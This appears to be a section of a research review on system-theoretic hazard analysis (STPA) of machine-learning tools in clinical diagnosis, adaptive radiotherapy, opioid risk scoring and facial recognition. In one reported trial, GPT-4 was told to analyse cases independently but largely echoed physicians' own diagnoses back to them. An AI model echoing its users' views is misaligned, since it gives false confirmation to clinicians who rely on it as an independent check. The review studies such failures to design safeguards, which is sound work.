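Several of the guidelines are based on the idea that clinicians make better decisions when they can see the AI system's reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which newer language models have since surpassed.

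| Output from GPT-4 | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Followed a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% | 91–94% |

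The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was right or wrong. For the list of five, the table shows how often radiologists followed the top entry.

Step-by-step reasoning led to the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues think this is because it lets radiologists check the model's logic. The figures only partly support this explanation. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They also followed its correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94%) than when it was sound (91%). If they had been checking the logic, faulty reasoning should have made them hesitate, unless they already knew the diagnosis was correct.

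Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only an answer. In cases where the format didn't affect whether GPT-4 was right, the explanations had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference, and that step-by-step reasoning still did better after adjusting for the model's errors. The 30% figure is also fragile because it comes from only four cases, each assessed by 23 radiologists.

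The clearest warning is that radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong top entry at least twice as often as the other groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other diagnoses. A designer working from "consider alternatives" could easily choose such a list, because it seems like a natural way to encourage an open mind.

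### Asking for a judgement before the AI system answers

Another common safeguard is to make clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI system's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this safeguard, in which 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group consulted a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI system the case and their answers, read its response and revised. Doctors who did not know which group an answer came from scored its diagnoses, evidence and next steps.

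The group that saw the AI system's opinion first scored 85%, and the group that answered first ended on 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that saw the AI system's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, and this difference was significant. The AI system alone averaged 87%.

The physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI system's opinion. Afterward, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of their improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

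The trial therefore doesn't support the constraint that clinicians must judge first, at least with an AI system this good, but it doesn't rule the constraint out. Everett and colleagues did not plant wrong advice, so they can't say how often each group would have caught it. Committing to a judgment early might protect clinicians from bad advice and also make them slower to take good advice, which would fit what the dermatologists did.

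The trial also showed that the physician's answers influenced the AI system's diagnoses, even though the system was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and only 3% of the time when it had not. Its second opinion was therefore partly a repetition of the physician's own, and a physician could easily have taken the agreement as confirmation.

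In STPA terms, the clinician acts in the wrong order by giving the AI system a diagnosis before the system has recorded its own. The resulting constraint is that the interface must withhold the clinician's diagnosis until the AI system has produced its own. Engineers should enforce this by controlling what data the model receives, because the trial showed that a written instruction to the model was not enough.

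### Warnings and confidence scores

Reflection prompts and verification reminders depend on the assumption that clinicians who think harder will rely on the AI system more sensibly. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) provides some evidence against this, although its 52 participants were members of the public. They judged from images whether imaginary creatures had a bone disease, with advice from an AI system that was wrong on 12 of 40 images. Some participants were told the disease was life-threatening, saw a warning on the screen, and had a larger bonus at stake.

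These participants took longer over their decisions but gave more wrong answers when the AI system was wrong. In the low-stakes group, longer decisions were associated with keeping a right answer despite wrong advice. This association almost disappeared in the high-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people who can't verify their own judgement may defer to the AI system when under pressure. If clinicians react the same way, reminding them of the stakes could increase over-trust unless the reminder also gives them something to check.

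Asking clinicians how confident they feel is a poor test of whether a safeguard works. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians who used AI support were right 62.5% of the time when the AI system's suggestion was correct and 40.0% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Their confidence did not vary with the system's accuracy.

There is less evidence on displaying the AI system's confidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched what the AI system could do. It lists confidence signals among the factors that influenced this. Over-reliance or a similar bias still appeared in three of the 11, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

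The dermatologists in Küper's study could also see how confident the AI system appeared to be from how close its rating was to the end of the scale. But the researchers had set that distance at random, so it did not indicate whether the advice was right. A fair test of the confidence and agreement scores on Hagiwara's screen would use scores that are lower when the software is wrong, show them to only half the clinicians, and count wrong acceptances and wrong overrides separately in each group.

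## Radiotherapy adapted during treatment

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff have only minutes to decide whether the software's output is right, because the patient is already on the treatment couch and their organs are still moving. A dermatologist who doubts an AI system's opinion, by contrast, can order a biopsy and wait for the result. Hospitals also buy these radiotherapy systems ready-made, so a hospital that applies STPA to one can change its own training and routines but not the software.

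Radiotherapy uses radiation to kill cancer cells, usually over a series of sessions. Staff traditionally plan every session from one scan taken before treatment starts. But the bladder fills, gas moves through the bowel and tumours shrink, so the beam can miss part of the tumour or hit a healthy organ. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient at each session and software makes a new plan for that day's anatomy. Real-time adaptation follows the tumour's movement while the beam is on.

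### Which steps use machine learning

Varian's Ethos system makes new plans while the patient waits. Staff typically have 15 to 30 minutes for the adaptive steps (Shirai, Kishi and colleagues, 2026, *Development of CBCT-Guided Online Adaptive Radiotherapy*). In the table, the "target" is the tumour and any nearby tissue that may contain cancer cells.

| Step | What the software does | What staff do |
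|---|---|---|
| Outline nearby organs, such as the bladder | Finds them with machine learning | Correct the outlines |
| Outline the target | Stretches the original outline to fit today's scan, or copies it unchanged (conventional) | Physician corrects the outline |
| Make a plan | Recalculates the original plan and optimises a new one (mostly conventional) | Choose between the two |
| Check the dose | Recalculates it in a separate program (conventional) | Physicist reviews the result |
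| Scan again | Produces a second image | Check that the anatomy still fits the plan |

The organ outlines come from convolutional neural networks, a type of model suited to images. According to the manufacturer's summary for US regulators, reproduced in Innolitics' *Ethos Treatment Management (3.0); Ethos Treatment Planning (2.0)* (2024), the networks do not learn during use, so correcting a mistake does not prevent it from recurring. The manufacturer, Varian, accepted a network only if experts found that its outlines needed little or no adjustment in at least 80% of test cases. A network could pass even if one case in five needed substantial correction, so staff still need to review the outlines carefully.

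Varian's planning software also has an "intelligent" optimiser. Moazzezi, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *Prospects for daily online adaptive radiotherapy via ethos for prostate cancer patients*, call it AI-based, but the method they describe is mainly a search. The physician ranks the clinical goals, and the optimiser adjusts the weight of each one to get the best overall score. Hospitals can add a model, built from earlier plans, that estimates how low the dose to each organ could go.

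Synchrony, which runs on Accuray's Radixact treatment machine, adapts treatment in real time. It takes an X-ray image every three to six seconds, monitors the patient's surface when breathing moves the tumour, and shifts the metal parts that shape the beam. The published STPA of Synchrony describes no machine learning in the system. But staff have to judge whether the automatic tracking is good enough, so much of the analysis would be the same if the tracking used machine learning.

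### From process maps to a control structure

Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston installed Ethos in 2022. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) describes the STPA that hospital staff began before they had treated anyone with Ethos. The team consisted of four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists, who design treatment plans. Varian had trained all of them, but none had used Ethos to adapt a treatment. Radiation oncologists and therapists gave feedback but were not on the team, although they approve the outlines and run the machine.

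The hospital's equipment came from several vendors. A patient's information started in the hospital's own ordering system and passed through outlining software from MIM, Elekta's records system and two Varian planning programs, one of them Ethos. Another Varian program checked the dose.

The team first drew process maps of five stages, from the planning scan to treatment, showing how data moved between people and programs. They then combined the maps into one control structure, in which staff controlled the programs and each control action had a feedback path. The structure contained 119 control actions, which the team copied into a spreadsheet. The physicists worked through several actions together, then divided up the rest. A second physicist and the resident reviewed each step.

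They found 496 unsafe control actions (UCAs), about four per control action. Of these, 262 could lead to incorrect radiation and 448 to delays or a strained workflow, with many in both groups. The team also recorded 2,026 instances of 12 recurring causes. The most common were distraction or accidental omission (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and poor training (15.9%).

Ethos is not a controller in this diagram, so it has no UCAs of its own. Only one of the 12 recurring causes, "software failure or downtime", concerns software. There is no separate label for an outline that is wrong while the software is working normally.

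### Approving outlines in a hurry

Most of the UCAs that involved moving information between vendors' systems arose before or after the session at the couch. During the session, UCAs came mainly from the way staff used Ethos, and many occurred because someone did not review what the software had produced. Foote and colleagues do not count approvals under time pressure separately. Their figures imply about 348 mentions of rushing, which would cover 70% of the UCAs if no UCA has more than one mention. Rushing applies to too many UCAs to help a team decide which approval to fix first.

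Written in the *Handbook*'s form, two central UCAs might be:

- Physician approves the target outline when it misses part of the tumour.
- Physician approves the target outline too late, after the bladder has filled and moved the target.

A longer review makes the first less likely but increases the chance of a late approval. The second scan helps with late approvals because staff can use it to reposition the patient. At University Hospital Würzburg in Germany, staff moved the patient by an average of 2 millimetres after this scan. But moving the patient can't correct a change in an organ's shape.

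Foote and colleagues rated many UCAs in daily outlining as moderately detectable because an oncologist reviews the outlines before the software makes a plan. But that oncologist is under the same time pressure as everyone else and may be influenced by the software's draft. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues found in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* that the accuracy of physicians' corrected outlines depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI's original outlines.

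The hospital's timetable may add to the pressure. In the slides for *Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2024), Pursley, who also worked on the STPA, lists three adaptive sessions between 9:00 and 10:30 and three between 2:00 and 3:30, which suggests about 30 minutes each. The slides also cite a study in which adapted sessions averaged 34.5 minutes. At that pace, the third patient of the morning would start nine minutes late.

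The control structure leaves out whoever sets the timetable. A constraint on the scheduler might be "scheduler must not book an adaptive session into a slot shorter than that type of treatment usually takes". The team's seven recurring mitigations include better-trained staff, oversight by physicists, team meetings and extra reviews. None of the seven gives staff more time, and some take up time.

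Adding people can also create problems. An extra expert may notice a bad outline, but the others have to find that person, explain the case and wait. In *Safety and Efficiency Analysis of Operational Decision-Making*, Wong, Byrne and colleagues applied STPA to decisions at the Ethos console with staff from four treatment centres. They found 97 hazardous scenarios. The largest number arose in editing outlines, and 17 came from using support staff. They recommend training the people already at the console to work with little or no support.

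### One omission and the changes that followed

One UCA in the Ethos analysis involves instructions for positioning the patient, which are in the records system but do not reach Ethos. A complete version would be "therapist does not enter the positioning instructions in Ethos when the patient needs them for treatment". Foote and colleagues suggest that the therapist may have forgotten to enter them or may not have known where to do so. They rated UCAs of this kind as hard to detect, so this one was among the 239 they considered for mitigation. They set aside the other 257 because existing checks would probably catch them.

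The hospital adopted measures that address both causes. It created a credentialing programme for all adaptive staff, which can teach therapists where the instructions go. A physicist also leads a short team meeting before each adaptive treatment, where someone can notice if the instructions are missing. Staff still have to copy information by hand. Linking the two systems would remove that step, but automation was the type of mitigation the team used least.

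The hospital also restricted plan checks to physicists with adaptive training and had a second physicist review each session after it was delivered. This review can't undo the dose already given, so its value depends on how many sessions remain. A serious error in one session affects about 3% of a 38-session course, but 20% of a five-session course.

### What the first year changed

Foote and colleagues kept updating the analysis through the first year of treatments, based on the staff's experience. Most feedback led to small changes in documents or workflows. They write that the new measures made staff more aware of weak points, which reduced the impact of UCAs but did not prevent them. They also expect that some measures may become unnecessary if adaptive treatment becomes routine.

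By publication, the hospital had delivered more than 600 adaptive sessions, and staff had seen no UCA that was missing from the analysis. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the list is complete. The team was still revising the analysis during the first year, and one question it asked about every control action, what happens if someone performs it incorrectly, is broad enough to cover many different errors.

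Before Ethos was used at Würzburg, Wegener, Käthner and colleagues analysed it with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which lists how each step could fail and scores each failure for likelihood, severity and detectability (*Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, 2024). In the first year, staff used an online form to report 126 problems, including those they caught in time. Of these, 66 were in adaptive treatments. The first analysis had anticipated many of the problems, but not all. For example, a target that only just fitted the machine's field during planning could become too long for it on the day of treatment.

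The two hospitals' results don't show that STPA predicts problems better than FMEA. Würzburg compared its reports with an analysis it had finished earlier, while Boston compared its experience with one it was still updating.

### Radixact Synchrony: outside analysts and a hospital team

In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026) divided the work differently. Four medical physicists experienced in hazard analysis led the STPA from outside the hospital. The clinical team, mainly two physicists and two radiation therapists, worked in a large public hospital that had recently installed two Radixact machines.

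Both teams chose the losses and hazards. The outside analysts then drew the control structure and wrote the UCAs and loss scenarios, which the clinical team reviewed. Both teams worked on the mitigations, and the clinical team was responsible for implementing them. This division of tasks spared the hospital's staff much of the work, though Hindmarsh and colleagues accept that the outside analysts may have missed scenarios. They estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 person-hours for a similar analysis.

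The analysts started in STAMP Workbench, a program for STPA, but switched midway to Capella, an open-source modelling program with an STPA add-on. They found Capella much better than spreadsheets for linking the parts of the analysis, though they still used spreadsheets to share results with the hospital.

| | Ethos | Radixact Synchrony |
|---|---|---|
| Control actions | 119 | 21 |
| UCAs | 496 | 108 |
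| Causes | 2,026 instances of 12 recurring causes | 595 loss scenarios |
| Selected for mitigation | 239 UCAs | 61 loss scenarios |
| How the team selected them | Existing checks might miss them | The clinical team found them interesting |

Both analyses produced four or five UCAs per control action, so most of the difference in the number of UCAs comes from how finely each team divided the work into control actions. The causes aren't comparable, because the Ethos team used labels such as "rushing" and "complacency", which are closer to the bare factors the *Handbook* warns against than to scenarios. Hindmarsh and colleagues used Thomas's structured version of step four and wrote a sentence for each scenario.

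The clinical team scored each of the 595 scenarios from 1 to 10 for how "interesting" it was, meaning new or specific to Synchrony, hard to mitigate, or not covered by existing checks. The lowest group contained 440 scenarios, many of them there because current practice already dealt with them. Over half of the 61 selected scenarios (34) involved control actions not directly connected to Synchrony, so an analysis of the new technology alone would have missed them. The scores did not measure how dangerous a scenario was, and recent events in the department influenced them.

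The clinical team was particularly interested in the tracking settings, which affect when the machine pauses the beam because the tumour's position is uncertain. If the limit on uncertainty is too loose, the beam may stay on when tracking is poor. However, frequent pauses make the treatment longer.

UCA-58 is "Treating radiation therapist does not provide Synchrony settings when plan is loaded for treatment". In some of its nine loss scenarios, the therapist thinks the default settings are suitable, or a colleague has chosen better ones but recorded them in the wrong place. The proposed mitigations are to test how the settings affect tracking, train therapists, write a quick reference guide and give the settings a fixed place in the patient's record. The hospital identified similar actions as its next steps, but Hindmarsh and colleagues do not report that it had completed them.

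### What a hospital can constrain and what it can't

Two other scenarios for UCA-58 are harder for a hospital to fix. In one, the settings revert to their defaults before treatment, and in the other, the therapist enters the right settings but they have no effect on the machine. Hindmarsh and colleagues treated the vendor's systems as black boxes because the hospital could change only their settings. This is sensible for a hospital that wants results it can act on, but it leaves the causes inside the software unexplained. Neither STPA team included an engineer from the manufacturer.

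This can leave out a lot, as experience at other hospitals shows. In *Clinical Practice-Based Failure Modes and Root Cause Analysis*, Zheng, Cummings and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 1,000 Ethos sessions at their own clinic. When staff fall back on the original plan, Ethos lines it up with the day's anatomy by maximising the combined overlap of all the target areas. In some patients, a large lymph-node target outweighed the smaller area where the prostate had been, so part of that smaller area received too little radiation. Staff could have lined up the smaller area by hand with conventional equipment, but not with Ethos. Zheng and colleagues put the frequency of such alignment problems at 4%.

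The table below divides possible constraints for problems reported or anticipated in these studies. Some of the changes suggested for manufacturers go beyond those proposed in the studies.

| Problem | What the hospital can require | What only the manufacturer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ethos outlines lymph nodes as bowel | A trained person must check the outlines before approval | The AI model |
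| Ethos lines up the original plan badly | Staff must check the day's dose before using that plan | The fixed alignment rule |
| Similar tools create outlines that do or do not update each day | Planner and physicist must confirm the type from a checklist | The design of the tools |
| Staff must record each delivered session by hand | A second person must check the entry | The link to the records system |
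| Synchrony settings go back to their defaults | Therapist must compare the settings on screen with the patient's record | Whether the software keeps them or gives a warning |

Most entries in the middle column are extra checks for people to do, often when time is short. Balaji, Wegener and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 FMEA studies in *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* and found that the most consistent weakness was in how people use the software under time pressure. Some checks are impossible. On Ethos machines without a newer imaging system, staff can't inspect the step that fits the old scan to the new one, although the dose calculation depends on it. Telling staff to look more carefully won't help with this, but a hospital can test the machine on dummy patients or buy the upgrade.

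Hospitals mostly control their own stop rules, which define when staff must not continue. Zheng's clinic stopped four sessions because gas had badly deformed the target or nearby organs. A hospital can also forbid treatment until someone has reviewed the second scan, which Würzburg's staff skipped at least three times. The manufacturer could enforce this more reliably by locking the beam. The hospital also has to specify what staff should do after stopping. Using the original plan when in doubt is risky because the alignment problem affects exactly that plan. The risk is greater if the hospital has reduced the safety margin around the target because it expected to adapt the plan.

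Neither STPA study measured error rates before and after its changes. Foote and colleagues explain that they couldn't isolate the effect because they were changing the workflow and the analysis at the same time. Hindmarsh and colleagues did not go beyond planning actions.

Zheng and colleagues did report before-and-after figures, though they did not use STPA. Before the clinic added a check to its workflow, planners had set up outlines that failed to update in three plans (10%). After the change, this happened in none. Three plans are too few to show how much the check helped, especially as staff were also gaining experience. A hospital planning an STPA could start recording such errors several months before it changes anything, including those that staff catch in time.

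## Risk scores and other machine-learning decisions about people

In radiotherapy, staff can see the software's output and stop the treatment if it looks wrong. But when software scores a patient as a likely drug misuser, the score goes to the doctor and the pharmacist, so the patient may be unable to see it or stop its use. The harm may also be one that safety engineers rarely analyse, such as discrimination. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues used STPA to look for harms like these.

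Jatho and colleagues' main case is a machine-learning score of how likely a patient is to misuse opioids and some other drugs. US doctors and pharmacists check it before they prescribe or dispense these drugs. Many states include such a score in their prescription drug monitoring programmes, which record who prescribes and receives the drugs. Jatho and colleagues confirmed that 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and Washington, DC) used one as a major part of their programme.

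The team consisted of five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. They had no access to a real scoring system or its data, so they analysed a hypothetical score that they pieced together from user manuals, pharmacy procedures and published research.

### Losses, from death to discrimination

The team first listed about 30 losses, then grouped them into five:

- **L-1:** death, injury or disability, including untreated pain
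- **L-2:** unequal benefits or harms between social groups
- **L-3:** social or economic injury, such as damage to work, reputation or privacy
- **L-4:** worse healthcare, for example when a doctor drops a patient
- **L-5:** pressure on patients to break the law or accept unsafe treatment

STPA lets stakeholders choose the losses, so an analysis can include these losses even though most would be unusual in an analysis of wheel brakes. The team based the social losses on a published classification of harms from algorithms. The classification distinguishes, for example, between a group receiving less treatment and a group having to answer more intrusive questions to get the same treatment.

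The 11 hazards in the analysis include over-prescribing, under-prescribing, a score that is too high or too low, and a patient giving up on the medical system. They also include "problematic/biased data", but in STPA that is a possible cause of a hazard, as is over-reliance in the study of AI-supported diagnosis.

### The control structure from regulator to patient

An earlier paper on the same score, *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022), describes who controls whom. State rules and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices these drugs, define the measures the programme uses to track doctors.

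| The programme controls | How | Feedback to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Tracks the amount prescribed and the average score of the doctor's patients; sends warning letters; may alert the police | Prescriptions, patients kept, amounts compared with a standard |
| Pharmacist | Requires a look at the score before the pharmacist fills a prescription | Prescriptions filled, reports |
| Patient | Assigns a risk score | Prescriptions, diagnoses, choice of doctor and pharmacy, arrests, method of payment, prescriptions for pets |

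The standard for doctors doesn't adjust for how ill their patients are, so a doctor who specializes in severe pain could look like a reckless prescriber.

A development team controls the score by choosing its goal, data and inputs. The researchers identified seven main control loops and analysed two of them: patient care and the developers' decisions about data.

### Unsafe control actions of the score and the prescriber

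Jatho and colleagues found 13 UCAs. Four belong to the score:

| How the score is unsafe | Resulting hazards |
|---|---|
| Not given, so it defaults to zero for a patient prone to addiction | Over-prescribing |
| Given | The doctor drops the patient; the patient gets less effective treatment or gives up on the medical system |
| Too low | Over-prescribing; too many missed cases |
| Too high | Under-prescribing; too many false alarms; all the hazards in the "given" row |

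The "given" row lacks a context. The researchers marked mistiming as not applicable, although a score based on old records could mislead a doctor. They also replaced the wrong-duration category with "too low" and "too high", which the *STPA Handbook* already covers under "given". The duration category would have been useful here, because a high score might stay on a patient's record long after the reason for it has gone.

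The other nine UCAs belong to the developers, who might, for instance, choose the wrong goal or too many inputs. None belongs to the doctor or the pharmacist, although they decide whether the patient gets the drug. Their refusals appear only as hazards. A fuller analysis could add UCAs like these for the doctor:

- **Not given:** Doctor does not prescribe an opioid when the patient needs one and no safer treatment works.
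- **Given:** Doctor prescribes an opioid when the patient is likely to overdose on it.
- **Mistimed:** Doctor prescribes an opioid too late, after the patient has started buying drugs illegally.
- **Wrong duration:** Doctor stops an opioid too soon, while the patient is physically dependent on it.

The paper doesn't state its constraints, but inverting the UCAs produces them. For example, the score must not be higher than the patient's risk warrants, and the doctor must not stop an opioid abruptly while the patient depends on it.

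### How often a high score is wrong

No score can fully meet the first of those constraints. Jatho and colleagues cite the economist Angela Kilby, who built models from the same kinds of data as the real scores. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true cases, and they made up only 37% of all true cases.

For 100,000 patients, this means:

- 1,000 patients are in the top 1%
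- 110 of them are true cases and 890 are false alarms
- 110 / 0.37 ≈ 297 true cases exist in total, so the top 1% misses 187

A doctor who refused everyone in the top 1% of scores would wrongly refuse about eight patients for each one correctly identified. The score is still informative, since true cases are about 37 times as common in this group as among all patients. It might be a reasonable basis for asking more questions but is a poor one for refusing treatment.

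The score may also have the wrong goal. States adopted these programmes to prevent addiction and overdoses, but Jatho and colleagues write that the score's goal is to reduce diversion (the illegal supply or misuse of prescription drugs). A doctor who refuses a patient may reduce diversion, but the patient may then die of an overdose on street drugs. They point out that prescribing and diversion fell as the programmes spread, while overdose deaths rose. This doesn't show that the scores caused deaths, because illegal fentanyl, a very strong opioid, also spread in those years.

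The team credits STPA with raising the mismatch immediately, whereas earlier researchers needed substantial work to find it. But those earlier findings were already available, so the team may have known what to look for. The evidence about the goal is also mixed, since the state manuals they read describe key inputs as predictive of accidental overdose death.

### One patient refused treatment

Ana, a hypothetical patient, has severe back pain after an accident, and safer treatments have failed. She has moved house twice, so she has used several doctors and pharmacies. She has no insurance and pays cash. Her dog takes a sedative that the programme records under her name. Her risk score is high. Her new doctor, who has already received one warning letter, refuses to prescribe an opioid. Ana buys pills from a dealer and overdoses.

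Her case falls under "score too high" in the published table, which would lead a designer to improve the model. The following loss scenarios and constraints, also constructed for this example, suggest other changes.

| Loss scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The score counts the dog's sedative as Ana's. | Programme must keep animals' prescriptions separate from their owners'. |
| The score treats several pharmacies as a sign of misuse, and the doctor doesn't know she has moved. | Screen must show the records behind a high score. |
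| The doctor thinks a high score means that Ana is probably misusing drugs. | Screen must show what share of patients with this score are true cases. |
| The doctor believes Ana but fears a second warning letter. | Programme must consider patients' medical needs before it warns a doctor. |
| Nobody records the refusal, so the programme never learns that it was wrong. | Programme must record refusals and follow up a sample of these patients. |

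The first three constraints would not help Ana if the fourth scenario is the real one, because a doctor with an accurate picture of the patient can still refuse in order to avoid trouble.

### Writing an unfair refusal as a hazard

Ana's refusal harmed her, but one case can't show whether the system is unfair to a group. Suppose a clinic refuses opioids to 10 of every 100 insured patients who need them and to 30 of every 100 who pay cash. Each refusal may look defensible, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares the groups. An analyst therefore needs two hazards:

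- **Individual:** A patient with severe pain does not receive adequate treatment. [L-1, L-4]
- **Group:** Patients with the same medical need have different chances of treatment because of their race, sex or method of payment. [L-2]

Inverting the second gives a constraint that engineers can test if they set a limit, such as a difference in refusal rates of no more than X percentage points. X depends on what people consider fair, so engineers can't calculate it the way they calculate a safe distance between aircraft from their speed and turning ability.

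The test also needs a measure of medical need that doesn't depend on the score. If the clinic treats a high score as proof that a patient shouldn't have opioids, and paying cash raises the score, cash payers will seem to need opioids less and the statistics won't show the unfairness.

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to recruitment at a machinery company and a public university. Its method is based on Preliminary Hazard Analysis, an older technique, and unlike STPA it rates each hazard's likelihood. Analysts also have to judge whether a difference in treatment is justified, since employers are supposed to distinguish between candidates. The study found fairness hazards in up to 27% of the elements of the recruitment processes. Staff agreed that the hazards were relevant and thought most of the proposed remedies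 were appropriate, but warned that circumstances might rule some out. The study didn't measure whether hiring became fairer.

### Who decides what counts as a loss

Jatho and colleagues treated patients as the most important stakeholders, followed by doctors and pharmacists. If a police force had done the analysis, it might have listed drug diversion as the main loss, and refusing a patient like Ana would hardly have counted as a danger. *Dosing Discrimination*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that the real platforms were designed for and funded by law enforcement agencies. It concludes that their scores are probably too high for several groups, including women and racial minorities with complex pain, poor or uninsured people, and people in rural areas. The algorithms are proprietary, so this conclusion is based on the kinds of information they use.

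Stakeholders' losses can also conflict within one analysis. *E-LENS* (2025), a method for checking the ethics of AI systems, gives loss of fairness and loss of reputation as examples. A company could protect its reputation by hiding evidence of unfairness, so listing both losses does not settle what the company should do.

For the prescription score, the first list of 30 losses included doctors' and pharmacists' licences and the cost of their liability insurance. The shorter list includes "occupational damage" without specifying whose. This hides the conflict in Ana's case, where refusing her protects the doctor's career but leaves her in pain. Separate entries would make the conflict visible, though STPA still wouldn't resolve it.

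Even if stakeholders ranked the patient's life above the doctor's licence, the ranking wouldn't change what a worried doctor does. The earlier paper on the score suggests also analysing each control relationship in reverse, because people change their behaviour when someone measures it. Suppose a doctor has 90 patients with a score of 200 and 10 with a score of 700, for an average of 250. If the doctor drops the 10 high-scoring patients, the average falls to 200 and the doctor looks safer, although no patient is better off.

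A constraint on the regulator could reduce the conflict. For example, the programme must not count a patient's score against a doctor who has documented the medical need for treatment. Treating Ana would then be less risky for the doctor. But the constraint might also protect a careless prescriber who writes convincing notes, so someone would have to check a sample of the notes.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) shows that affected people can help with the analysis. Participants used algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms governments use, to map how a public-sector algorithm is governed. The researchers asked them to concentrate on the control structure because the full method is complex, and later used the map in a full STPA. But analysts choose losses before they draw the control structure. If affected people help only with the control structure,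 they can explain who has power over them, but someone else will already have decided which outcomes count as losses.

### Facial recognition in criminal investigations

The second case in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* is software that compares a photograph of a suspect with a police database. Jatho and colleagues separated losses to individuals, such as a college place lost through a wrongful arrest, from losses to society, such as less confidence in the courts. They found 21 hazards and 32 UCAs. In one scenario, the software picks out an innocent person who resembles the suspect, a witness wrongly confirms the match, and the police get an arrest warrant.

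All 32 UCAs belong to the development team, whose work the analysts divided into framing the problem and choosing data, building the model, and monitoring it in use. In one UCA, the team fails to define measures of success that cover social harm. A team that looks only at overall accuracy might be satisfied with 99.9%, but software that accurate would misidentify about 5,400 people if police ran it on all of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults.

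The analysis lists no unsafe control actions for the investigator, just as the prescription analysis lists none for the doctor. An obvious one would be "investigator requests a warrant when the match is the only reliable evidence". Constraining only the developers would leave investigators free to treat a match as proof.

### PHASE and its three case studies

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses the development and use of three AI systems. Based on this analysis, it presents a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), which adapts STPA's four steps for people who build machine-learning products.

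| Case | Type of machine learning | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, in the Netherlands | Linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs | A clinician |
| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes, in Canada | Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards | The software |
| Pictures for planning a film | Generative models that turn text into images | A film-maker |

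The researchers divided each case into three parts and drew a control structure for each. The parts usually covered preparing data or building the model, putting the model into a product, and using it.

The sepsis warning, like a dose recommendation, can be either feedback or a control action. It is feedback when physicians are free to ignore it and a control action when their hospital requires them to use it, so the researchers drew a diagram for each case. Analysts using PHASE are expected to consider such changes of role from the start. The sepsis system was running only in the background for research, so the researchers had to analyse simulated use.

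### Extending the control structure back to development

The insulin case shows most clearly why the analysis should include development. For the working device, the researchers found 17 UCAs, which mainly involved too much or too little insulin. None was directly about a social or ethical risk. When they analysed the design of the model, they found that developers might train it in a simulation that leaves out under-represented groups, so that its doses suit those patients badly. The system was built partly because clinical trials often exclude people from minority groups and people with several illnesses, so its design could repeat that problem. An analyst who looked only at the pump would see a wrong dose but not its cause in the training.

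The image case has more people in its control structure. A responsible-AI team sets requirements for the training data, and a product team turns these into filters that remove images and captions from the dataset. One UCA, written in the *Handbook*'s form, would be "responsible-AI team provides filter requirements too late, after the product team has prepared the training data".

In one loss scenario, the responsible-AI team has too many reviews to finish. The product team goes ahead with old filters, which may let harmful images through or remove pictures of some groups. The guideline leaves the writing of safety requirements to other guidance, but a suitable constraint would be that the product team must not prepare the data until it has requirements for the intended use. Managers would then also have to give the reviewers enough time. (AI companies face similar problems when they oversee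 their own coding agents.)

The analysis produced 22 UCAs for the data stage, 16 for putting the model into a product and 9 for the film-maker's use of it. As in the earlier studies, these totals don't show which part is most dangerous.

### What STPA revealed and what had to change

Rismani and colleagues conclude that STPA helped them see hazards that arise between parts of a system, include social causes, trace a harm to someone who could prevent it, and update the analysis as the system changes. For example, a doctor's wrong diagnosis might come from missing training data, a badly trained model or a misunderstood alarm. An investigator can use the control structure to decide where to look, but still needs evidence to determine which cause was responsible.

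PHASE changes step one of STPA the most. It adds losses of performance and social harms to the usual physical losses, and it draws the boundaries of the analysis around processes that people can control. Developers can choose data and tests, but they have limited control over what a model learns.

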